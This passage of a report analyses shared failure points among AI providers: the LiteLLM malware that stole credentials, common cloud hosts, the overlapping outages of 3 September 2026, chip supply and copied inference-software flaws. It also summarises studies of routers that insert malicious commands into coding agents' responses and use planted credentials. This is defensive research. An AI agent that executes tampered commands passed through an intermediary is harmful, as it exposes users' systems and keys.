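Sources disagree about how long the two malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, and an alert from NHS Digital, which handles technology for England's health service, gives start and end times almost three hours apart. PyPI's account is more credible than LiteLLM's because PyPI imposed the block and received its first report of the malware 79 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the software between 10:39 and 16:00 that day to check for the malicious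 versions.

The malicious code searched each machine for credentials and sent them to a server outside LiteLLM's control. According to LiteLLM, it looked for database passwords, keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, keys for logging in to other machines, and secrets stored in programs' settings. Those settings often include keys for AI providers. According to NHS Digital, the code could run even if no program on the machine was using LiteLLM. A company that kept keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on an affected machine could therefore have all three stolen without a breach at any of those providers.

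People had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version automatically. The attack did not affect customers of the company's hosted service, LiteLLM Cloud, or users of its official packaged server, which has fixed versions of its components. Running one's own gateway keeps requests away from an outside operator, but in this case it left people who automatically installed the newest version more exposed than the hosted customers.

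A later estimate, reported in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, put the damage at over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test programs. The report is an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary that gives no method for the estimate. The number of pipelines is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads. One download can serve several pipelines through a company's internal copy, but the estimate may also include pipelines that could have fetched the malicious code but didn't, so it is safer to read it as a measure of possible exposure than as a count of thefts. One known victim was Mercor, an AI recruiting start-up that lost customer data, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*.

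LiteLLM replaced its credentials, separated the parts of its build system and released a clean version on 30 March. Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a separate flaw that let any authorised user of a shared LiteLLM server obtain the provider keys stored there. The developers released fixes in August, but these protected only the companies that installed them. The usual advice to wait before updating would have kept out the March malware, but it would also have delayed these fixes.

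### Tests of cheap and free routers

The operator of a gateway can also be the attacker. Requests are encrypted on the way to the gateway and on the way to the provider, but the gateway has to decrypt them in between, so a dishonest operator can read the insurer's claims or change the answers. This is most dangerous for AI agents, programs that let a model run commands or use other software, because changing an answer may change the command an agent runs.

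In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers to find out how often this happens. They bought access to 28 from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they sent each router tasks from a coding agent in an isolated environment and watched what the returned commands did. They also planted credentials to see whether anyone would use them.

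One of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) and eight of the free ones (2%) inserted malicious code, but a single paid case is very weak evidence about whether paying makes a router safer. Two of the nine did so only under certain conditions, so a short trial could have missed it. Seventeen free routers used planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one took money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the researchers had set up.

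These rates do not apply to gateways in general. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and Crosley notes that the study left out routers built for large companies. Liu and colleagues define routers to include Bedrock and Azure OpenAI, but they drew their sample from the resale market. The study is good evidence about cheap access from unknown sellers, but it provides no evidence of misconduct by Amazon, Microsoft or OpenRouter.

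The study also found sharing that buyers could hardly have detected. One reseller may buy access from another, which may buy from a third, while the customer sees only the first. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, and strangers' traffic soon began to pass through them. That traffic included 440 coding sessions and exposed 99 credentials. Customers of two apparently unrelated resellers could therefore have been sending their work through the same insecure machine.

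A smaller test later in the year had milder results. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no inserted code in 3,332 answers. However, four relays returned requests to use outside software although the researchers had forbidden this, and five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) than the official API did for identical requests. Some relays also answered knowledge questions differently from the official models, so they may not have been serving those models.

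The two studies are compatible. Wu and colleagues chose relays with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal, and they sent single harmless requests, which might not trigger an attack aimed at agents. Their sample was also small. Liu and colleagues found that 2.1% of relays inserted code. At that rate, a random sample of 20 relays would include none that did so about two-thirds of the time.

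### Keeping another way through

The simplest protection against a gateway's outage is a direct connection to at least one provider. In the earlier calculation, connecting directly to one of the two providers would cut the vendor's downtime from about six hours a year to about 56 minutes, because the gateway's failure would matter only if that provider was also down. Some software already supports this. Nous Research's *Provider Runtime*, the documentation for the Hermes agent, lists direct connections to Anthropic and Google alongside the gateways of OpenRouter and Vercel.

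The direct connection needs its own key. If the vendor stores it on the same machine as the gateway's keys, malware like that in LiteLLM can steal them all. Storing it elsewhere lets the vendor cancel the gateway's keys after a break-in and keep working through the direct connection. Using a separate key for each product also limits the damage, because a thief who gets one cannot use the others and the vendor can see which one leaked.

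For a gateway that the vendor runs itself, PyPI recommends locking every component to a version whose contents the installer can verify. It also suggests waiting, for example, three days before installing any new release. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions within hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because delaying them leaves known flaws open.

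None of this stops a dishonest operator from reading requests. Xie and colleagues built a gateway called AEGIS that handles the text inside a sealed area of the processor, which the operator's software cannot inspect. The customer's program checks that the sealed area is running the approved code before sending the request. The operator can still see who is sending requests, how long they are and where they go, but not what they contain. In tests, the design blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues described and added about six milliseconds to each request. It does not improve availability, because the operator can still fail to deliver a request.

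Providers could sign their answers so that a customer's program could detect any change made on the way. According to Crosley, Liu and colleagues found no major provider that did this for the commands it sends to agents. Even with signatures, the gateway could still read the request. For its most sensitive claims, the insurer could avoid the gateway by connecting directly to the provider, but this would require a separate contract and some extra code.

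A direct connection that nobody uses can fail unnoticed, because keys expire and providers change their interfaces. The vendor can guard against this by sending a small share of its ordinary requests through it every day. The direct account also needs enough reserved capacity to handle all of the product's requests.

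## Which clouds and data centres do rival AI providers share?

A vendor that connects directly to two providers avoids a shared gateway, but both providers may still run their models on the same company's computers. Serving large models takes more data centres than most AI developers own, so they rent from cloud companies, specialist hosts and sometimes each other. In May 2026 Anthropic signed a deal to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. SpaceX owns the data centre and also owns xAI (now also called SpaceXAI), which makes the rival model Grok.

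A power failure or break-in at Memphis could therefore affect both Claude and Grok, although the lease does not cause the two models to share any new mistakes. SpaceX could also refuse to renew the lease.

### Who rents from whom

Companies usually announce their largest hosting contracts, and publicly traded hosts disclose some of them in filings. The table lists the main arrangements and the month each became public. It is incomplete because companies can keep smaller contracts private.

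| Provider | Main hosts | Rivals that use the same host |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CoreWeave (March 2025); Oracle (July 2025); Microsoft (renewed October 2025); Amazon (November 2025) | Anthropic at Amazon and Microsoft; Meta and Mistral at CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Amazon (November 2024); Google (expanded October 2025); Microsoft (November 2025); SpaceX's Colossus 1 (May 2026) | OpenAI at Amazon and Microsoft; Google in its own cloud; possibly xAI in Memphis |
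| Google | Its own data centres | Anthropic |
| xAI | Its own centres in Memphis (from 2024); Microsoft (May 2025) and Oracle (June 2025) also offer Grok | Possibly Anthropic in Memphis; OpenAI at Microsoft and Oracle |
| Meta | Its own data centres; CoreWeave (September 2025) | OpenAI and Mistral at CoreWeave |
| Mistral | Microsoft (February 2024); CoreWeave (March 2025); its own centre in France (planned June 2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic at Microsoft; OpenAI and Meta at CoreWeave |

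OpenAI and Anthropic led Menlo's survey of business use, so many buyers will pair them, and both rent from Amazon and Microsoft. This overlap is less alarming than it looks because each has several other hosts, and two providers that rent from Amazon don't necessarily share a building or even a country. It is also often unclear from announcements whether the capacity is for training new models or for answering customers. If a data centre is used only for training, customers might not notice its loss that day.

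### From the building to the network edge

Whether a failure at a shared host can stop two products depends on what they share. The narrowest case is a building, where a fire or cooling failure stops the machines inside. Cloud companies group nearby buildings into regions, which share network connections and some services. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's suppliers cut traffic into and out of a single region and began a seven-hour disruption. OpenAI reports that service first recovered after about three and a half hours, but that the supplier's automatic defences against floods of traffic then caused a second wave of errors. A rush of returning users may have triggered those defences, because it can look much like an attack.

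Each cluster, or group of machines, in a data centre relies on a control system, the software that decides which machine runs which program and helps programs find each other. In December 2024 OpenAI installed a new monitoring tool on its hundreds of clusters. The tool made every machine in a cluster send demanding requests to the control system at once, as Willison recounts in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. The control systems of most large clusters failed, and almost all of OpenAI's products went down for four hours. Spare machines elsewhere are little help if they receive the same faulty change.

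A product can also fail at login while its model is working normally. OpenAI reported that in one incident, a configuration update stopped an internal service from retrieving user data. Login failed intermittently, and users of ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex saw errors. If two products let staff sign in through the same outside account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, both depend on that account's provider, even if their models run on different continents.

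The last layer is the network edge, the servers close to users that receive traffic, filter out attacks and pass the rest on. Many companies rent this layer from Cloudflare. If the insurer asks a vendor where its product runs and the vendor says "Amazon", that answer probably covers the buildings and the region, but not the edge or the login service.

### Three cloud failures in 2025

The large cloud failures of 2025 occurred at different layers, and their causes are public.

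On 12 June 2025 Google Cloud failed around the world. Google traced the failure to the program that checks whether each request to its cloud is allowed. A new policy with blank fields spread to every region within seconds and made the program crash, so customers with machines in several Google regions had trouble in all of them at once. Cloudflare also failed in part that day because one of its storage services relied on Google Cloud. A company that had chosen Cloudflare partly to avoid relying on Google could still be affected. The reported problems at OpenAI were with some ways of logging in, not with its models.

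Amazon's failure on 20 October 2025 began in one region, Northern Virginia. Two automated processes that maintain internet addresses conflicted and deleted the regional address of DynamoDB, a widely used database. Programs could no longer find the database, and other Amazon services that needed it failed too. Perplexity, an AI search engine, went down, and its chief executive blamed Amazon. The database's separate copies in other regions kept working, so a backup in another Amazon region was much more useful than a backup in another Google region had been in June.

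On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare distributed a faulty file across its network. For about three hours, people could not open ChatGPT, the video tool Sora or OpenAI's developer site in a browser, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI's mobile apps and API were unaffected. OpenAI attributes the errors to a faulty configuration at an outside network provider. It does not name the provider, but the timing suggests it was Cloudflare. News coverage that day also listed Claude's website among those affected.

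If the insurer's staff had used ChatGPT in a browser and a wrapper that called OpenAI's API, they would have lost ChatGPT but kept the wrapper, although both depended on OpenAI's models. A single fault stops two products that share a model only if it is in the model or in something else both depend on.

### The morning of 3 September 2026

The outages of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT on 3 September 2026 are harder to explain. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. Sources disagree about when each outage started and ended, but on the widest estimate all three began within about 95 minutes.

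| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Errors ended (UTC) | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 or 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue", with no site named |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at the Memphis centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:30, 14:43 or 14:58 | 16:15 or 16:55 | A routing error from 14:43 to 15:17, followed by more errors |

Most of the disagreement comes from mixing different kinds of record. Users began to complain about ChatGPT on the outage-tracking site Downdetector at roughly 14:30, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). OpenAI later put the start of its routing error at 14:43, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The incident on its status page began at 14:58, according to Notebookcheck. Anthropic posted its first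 notice about Claude at 13:26. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure but dates Claude's first errors seven minutes before Grok's.

Notebookcheck records a separate fault in Claude Sonnet 5 earlier the same day, from 12:37 to 12:56. The larger fault affected Anthropic's most capable models: two generations of Mythos and Fable and three versions of Opus. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notices, shows that Anthropic had identified the cause by 13:41 but did not announce a fix until 16:06. By 15:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing.

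SpaceXAI was the most forthcoming of the three companies. It blamed an outage at "our Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but did not name them. Engadget reports that the company did not say what went wrong in Memphis, although Elon Musk promised corrective action.

ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime, although suspicion had first fallen on the big clouds. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. Google's Gemini seems to have had at most a minor problem. Users complained, but Google never reported an outage, as Schoon (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*. Notebookcheck counts around 500 Downdetector reports for Gemini, compared with a peak of more than 35,000 for ChatGPT in the United States. Google did, however, acknowledge a narrower fault with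 newly created API keys, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

SpaceX had been renting data centre capacity to Anthropic since May, but International Business Times also described the rival services as built on distinct infrastructure, which made the timing look stranger than it was.

### Did the Memphis outage take down Claude?

There is good evidence that Anthropic had leased Colossus 1 and that an outage in Memphis affected some of SpaceXAI's tenants. But neither company has confirmed that the machines that failed were serving Claude at the time, and Xinhua reported the next day that public information did not establish a common cause.

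The timing makes a link likely. *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (Tomas, 2026) lists 55 incidents reported by Anthropic that month, or about one every 12 hours. If incidents occurred at random at that rate, one would begin within seven minutes of Grok's failure, before or after, about 2% of the time. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because faults tend to cluster in working hours. People also notice coincidences after the fact, and a few this unlikely are bound to occur across several providers and hundreds of days. Still, few such coincidences involve a provider that rents an entire data centre from the other company.

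According to IsDown's machine-written summary, users saw errors labelled "Overloaded". A provider could return such errors after losing some of its computers or during an unexpected surge in requests. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, which may mean that Anthropic moved work to its other hosts or that the two faults were unrelated.

Two details fit the Memphis explanation less well. Claude's errors began before Grok's, although status pages are rarely accurate to within a few minutes. And if Anthropic had all of Colossus 1, Grok should have been running elsewhere, such as in SpaceX's second Memphis centre, Colossus 2. One fault could have stopped both models only if the centres shared something, perhaps a network connection, or if Grok still used part of Colossus 1.

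The evidence of a shared cause is much weaker for ChatGPT. Its routing error began 73 minutes after Grok's failure, OpenAI gave a different explanation, and SpaceX is not among its announced hosts. OpenAI has since published an account of its incident, but a similar one from Anthropic that named the site would be more useful for establishing what happened in Memphis.

Some customers could probably have kept using Claude that morning. Anthropic's list of affected models included no version of Sonnet, so a product that could fall back on Sonnet might have kept working. Claude may also have remained available through Amazon and Google, since neither reported a cloud outage. But Cursor went down along with Grok and Claude. Those two models come from competing developers but may have been running on machines owned by one company, SpaceX, which had bought Cursor less than three weeks earlier.

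### When users all switch at once

Some users suggested instead that ChatGPT failed because people who could not reach Grok or Claude had switched to it and overloaded it. ITPro reports this only as speculation. OpenAI mentioned a routing error, which does not support this explanation, although heavy traffic can expose a routing fault that is harmless in lighter traffic.

This kind of overload can happen without a shared component. OpenAI and Google would have to handle 71% more requests if they took on all of Anthropic's business customers, based on Menlo's mid-2025 shares. If each can handle 20% more than its usual load, they would be overloaded once about 28% of Anthropic's requests moved to them. If OpenAI failed too, and a third of both failed providers' requests went to Google, Google's load would almost double.

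Software can make an outage worse by retrying failed requests. If a program immediately retries each failed request three times, one request becomes four when the provider is least able to answer. The extra load can keep a service down after engineers have fixed the original fault. Programs can reduce this load by waiting longer after each failure and varying the wait, so that thousands of them don't all try again in the same second.

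Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity were all down on the same morning. ChatGPT had already failed overnight. On its site, Perplexity blamed a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. The surge could have come from people leaving ChatGPT, but the companies did not confirm the cause.

Providers also see demand rise at the same time, when American offices open, so several can run short of capacity at once even if no customers switch between them. The outages of 3 September began at about 9:30 a.m. New York time. If an outage starts at that hour, the insurer's second provider is likely to be busy already, wherever its data centres are.

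The insurer could not see this risk on a map of hosts, because two providers with no building, region or cloud in common could still fail on the same morning if one could not absorb the other's customers. As CircleID points out, separate failures that overlap cause much the same trouble as a shared one for an organisation whose only fallback is to switch between a few outside providers. Having staff do the work by hand for a few hours, or running a smaller model on the insurer's own machines, would be less exposed to a rush of customers switching providers.

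### Overlapping faults on 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Claude, Microsoft 365 and Cloudflare all had faults. According to Newsbricks (2026), Anthropic acknowledged at 09:58 UTC that some people could not log in to Claude or Claude Code. It soon deployed a fix, but a second period of errors followed. Cloudflare's fault affected Durable Objects, a service that runs other companies' programs and stores their data.

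Newsbricks found no sign of a single cause, but it did find that Microsoft's disruption affected the feature that links Claude to Microsoft 365. Someone who asked Claude to summarise their e-mail could have received an error because Outlook was failing, even if Claude was working. This would not explain why other users could not log in to Claude.

Overlaps like this are common enough to be explained by chance. Tomas reports that Anthropic's incidents in February 2026 lasted 307 minutes on average. There were 55 of them, so they totalled about 281 hours, or 42% of the month if none overlapped. Many affected only one model or feature, but if Microsoft or Cloudflare had failed at a random moment that month, there would have been up to a 42% chance that Claude already had an incident open. Two faults on the same day are therefore very weak evidence of a shared component, while faults that start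 within minutes of each other, as on 3 September, are considerably stronger evidence.

### Ookla's count of disruption days

Ookla, which owns Downdetector, counted six major disruption days at four AI services in the first three months of 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Ookla analysed 3.72 million problem reports from American users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. The reports covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two clouds, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure.

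Ookla counted a day as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports (IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, 2026). This lets Ookla compare services of different sizes, but the threshold is very low for services that normally receive few reports. A service with a median of 20 reports a day passes it at 201, while one with a median of 2,000 needs more than 20,000.

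Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days in early 2026, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes that Claude received almost no reports in early 2025. If Ookla calculated one median for the whole period, those quiet months would have lowered it, and a fairly ordinary day in 2026 could have passed the threshold because Claude had many more users. The increase from six to 51 is therefore good evidence that more people were running into problems with Claude, but much weaker evidence that AI services in general had become eight times less reliable.

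The totals also count each service separately, so a day on which two services failed counts twice. They don't show how often both failed on the same day, which is what a buyer with two providers needs to know. Even if the services had nothing in common, about one of ChatGPT's two bad days would be expected to coincide by chance with one of Claude's 39 in a 90-day quarter.

Luke Kehoe, who led Ookla's analysis, argues that businesses that use AI take on the risks of both the cloud and the provider's own software for running models. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 support his argument. But Downdetector reports cannot separate the two, because a user who sees an error does not know whether it came from the model, the login service or the network edge.

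Downdetector also has a hidden dependency on Cloudflare. The Cloudflare failure that kept people out of ChatGPT on 18 November 2025 also disrupted Downdetector's website and API, so some people who wanted to report that ChatGPT was down may have been unable to. IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and Explorer* (2025) records that the incident lasted about 22 hours.

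## What can go wrong through shared chips and inference software?

Two providers can use data centres with different owners, regions and power supplies but still run the same accelerators and inference software. Shared chips and shared software cause problems at different speeds. If a chip factory stops, every provider gets fewer new computers over the following months, but existing machines keep working. A flaw in popular inference software may expose every provider that runs it within hours of attackers learning about it.

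The insurer would probably read about a chip shortage in the news and have months to prepare, but it might learn of a software flaw only after someone had used the flaw to steal claim files.

### Rival chips from one manufacturer

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design accelerators but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts the wafers into dies, which do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the dies quickly. TSMC then joins dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called packaging. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) how much of each input goes to the four leading American designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon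 and AMD.

Competing chips can come from the same production process. Nvidia's B200 and B300 belong to TSMC's 5-nanometre family, a generation of manufacturing technology, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 are also 5-nanometre chips, while Google's TPU v7, AMD's MI350 and Nvidia's Rubin use the newer 3-nanometre generation. Chips from one family may come from different factories, because TSMC has several. But a blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips, would cut the supply of all these chips.

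A list of suppliers can hide a shared dependency. Nvidia says in filings quoted by PolicyRisk that it uses both TSMC and Samsung to make wafers. But according to Epoch AI, TSMC makes both the Hopper and Blackwell generations of Nvidia's accelerators, so Samsung is not a backup for those chips.

| Input | Suppliers | Concentration | Share the four designers used in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | TSMC and a few smaller rivals | TSMC has about 90% of advanced capacity | About 11% |
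| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | Nearly all by the second half of the year |
| Packaging | TSMC | TSMC's method goes into virtually all high-end accelerators | Nearly all early in the year, 80–85% later |

The 90% figure is an estimate, and Epoch AI's calculations give a range of 85% to 95%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives a lower figure because it covers all contract chipmaking, including older and simpler chips that more companies can make.

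The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The market is less lopsided than a year earlier, when SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. But if SK Hynix stopped production, Samsung and Micron would still have to roughly double their sales to replace it. News reports often give shares of all DRAM, which includes high-bandwidth memory. By that measure, China's CXMT is a fourth large supplier with 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). But Counterpoint Research lists no Chinese company among the makers of high-bandwidth memory, so CXMT does not give accelerator makers another supplier.

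The scarcest input has changed. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity. Memory then ran short. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

Dies were easier to get because the designers used only about a ninth of the advanced supply and could outbid companies that make phones and PCs. Outbidding them works in a shortage but would not help if TSMC stopped production, since there would be no wafers to bid for. It may also be getting harder, as TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports continued supply constraints in the advanced processes used for AI processors.

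### Why a supply shock takes months to arrive

If TSMC's factories closed, both of the insurer's assistants would still work the next day, because a model that is already running needs no new chips. Accelerators generally last several years, and many that companies bought in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

New computers would also keep arriving for a while. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the time from a finished wafer to a shipped accelerator at about ten weeks, while an estimate elsewhere on its site is 16 weeks. Another Epoch AI analysis assumes about three months between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre. If TSMC stopped making wafers but kept packaging chips, providers could therefore keep switching on new machines for about five to seven months. If packaging stopped too, they could do so for about three months, or somewhat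 longer if chip designers had finished chips in stock. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished products in January 2026, valued at production cost.

After that, demand would outgrow supply. For example, a provider that can handle 20% more than its usual load, and whose customers send 5% more requests each month, would run out of spare capacity in less than four months without new machines. It could ration access, raise prices or rent computers from someone else, though it would be bidding against other providers for them. Some would be available to rent, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the same Epoch AI analysis.

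For a buyer with two providers, the loss of spare capacity may matter more than the price, because neither provider could then take on the other's customers in an outage.

The memory shortage of 2026 is a mild version of such a shock. Some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year earlier, and SK Hynix has sold out through 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. The visible damage has been to other industries. Microsoft's Xbox costs 33% more than a year ago, and Apple has raised laptop and phone prices, while AI companies have been rich enough to outbid other buyers.

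Forecasts of when the shortage will end vary. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). SK Hynix's chief financial officer expects shortages through 2030. Memory companies gain when customers fear a long shortage and sign long contracts, so their forecasts deserve some caution. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also describes shortages across industries, but it raises the risk that manufacturers will build too much capacity.

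A government can cut off supply faster than a shortage can. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American export controls effectively closed that market. A Chinese chip designer that had bought from all three memory makers would have lost all three under one set of rules, though its customers' existing machines would have kept running.

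### The software between model and chip

Inference software shared by two models can make both give the same wrong answer, and it can also let an intruder in. Sharing a chip manufacturer does not cause such matching errors.

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, and it needs several layers of software to answer a question. Developers use PyTorch, a free library that began at Meta, to write, train and run models. vLLM and SGLang are free inference programs built on PyTorch. They process requests from many users in batches to keep the chips busy. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM does a similar job and is tuned for Nvidia's chips. Beneath these programs, a compiler or library from the chip's designer translates the model's arithmetic into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia provides CUDA for its chips, and Google provides the XLA compiler for its TPUs.

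Anyone can download these programs, so there is no complete record of who uses them. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that SGLang's project page lists xAI, Cursor, LinkedIn, Nvidia and AMD as adopters, along with the cloud services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An adopter may run its main product on SGLang or may only have tried it in one team. *ShadowMQ* does not name OpenAI or Anthropic as adopters. Hosts that serve openly published models are probably the most likely to share these programs, because they compete on price and the programs cost nothing.

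### A flaw that spread by copying

In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, which sells security software, found a serious flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its models. The code accepted messages from other machines without enough checks, so an outsider who could reach the server might run programs on it and use them to steal customers' requests or the model itself. Meta fixed its code that October.

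Oligo Security then found nearly identical flaws in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve had the problem too. Different teams maintain these programs, some of which compete, but developers had copied code from one to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

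The evidence of copying is strong for SGLang but weaker for Nvidia, because Oligo Security points to no copied file in TensorRT-LLM. Nvidia's programmers may have made the same mistake on their own, since the unsafe function was convenient and its documentation did not warn about the danger. Oligo Security adds that coding assistants such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe, which is another way the mistake can spread.

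vLLM and Nvidia released repairs in May 2025, and Modular followed in June. vLLM made a newer engine without the flaw its default, while Nvidia added a check on where messages come from. By then at least seven months had passed since Meta's repair, and anyone who had studied it could have looked for the same weakness elsewhere. When Oligo Security published its findings in November 2025, SGLang's repair was incomplete and Sarathi-Serve had none.

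If several programs use one shared component, its maintainers can fix a flaw once, and every program gets the fix with its next update. If teams have copied the code instead, each team has to discover that it has a copy and then fix it. A vendor's list of the software packages in its product would not reveal the copied code, because those lines are now part of another package.

Nobody knows how many services were at risk. Oligo Security found thousands of machines that used the same messaging software and accepted connections from the public internet, and some clearly ran AI models for customers. But that count includes machines without the flaw. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw in Meta's code, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo Security demonstrated attacks on Nvidia's and Modular's software but reports no real break-in that used the flaw.

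Suppose the insurer's two vendors had hosted their own models in early 2025, one with vLLM and the other with SGLang. The same technique might have worked against both, but the intruder would have had to break into each vendor separately, and a vendor that kept its servers off the public internet would have been much harder to reach. The insurer would therefore have been better protected than if both vendors had used one gateway.

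A faulty update is less likely than an attack to hit two providers at once. Each provider decides when to install a new version, so the first to install a bad one may suffer an outage that warns the others. An attacker can try every exposed provider on the same day.

### One model on three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and sells it directly and through Amazon and Google. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes where each occurred.

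| Bug | Where it occurred | Models affected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Anthropic's own service, Amazon and Google, at very different rates | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; the last repair was due by 18 September |
| Stray characters and broken code | TPU servers for Anthropic's own API | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault | TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; removed between 4 and 12 September |

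The routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts, and was unrelated to the type of chip. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's service and below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second bug came from a wrong setting on TPU servers. It occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer or make obvious errors in code.

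The compiler fault was harder to find. Claude writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then choosing among the most likely ones. Anthropic spread this calculation over many TPU chips and used a shortcut in Google's compiler to find the most likely tokens quickly. For some combinations of model and workload, the shortcut returned completely wrong tokens. A temporary fix that Anthropic wrote in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide the fault. Engineers removed the fix the following August because they believed they had solved the underlying problem, and this exposed the fault.

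Neither TPU bug affected Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud services. A vendor that bought the same Claude model through Amazon therefore avoided two of the three bugs completely and nearly all of the third. Two copies of one model tend to share errors that come from training, but an error added by the servers or the compiler may appear in only one of them.

Using several kinds of chip also gives a company more places to make mistakes, but it makes it less likely that everything will break at once. The two TPU bugs couldn't have occurred if Anthropic had run Claude only on Nvidia's chips, but could have reached many more customers if it had used only TPUs. A mixture offers much less protection against a production halt at TSMC, which makes all three kinds of chip.

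The mixture of chips also makes testing harder, because Anthropic has to check each infrastructure change on every type of chip and in every configuration. Because the bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, users' complaints seemed to contradict each other, and Anthropic began its investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. The delay was also partly due to Anthropic's standard tests, which missed the problem in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and to privacy rules that limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, begun extending its quality checks to run continuously on live systems, and replaced the compiler shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

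Customers can do a smaller version of this testing. A vendor with access to Claude through both Anthropic and Amazon could send the same hundred old claims to both services every day and compare the error rates. Answers vary by chance, so one odd summary would be weak evidence of a fault. The daily comparison would soon reveal a fault that spoiled 16% of answers, but would probably miss one that spoiled 0.18%.

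## Do models fine-tuned from one open base share its faults?

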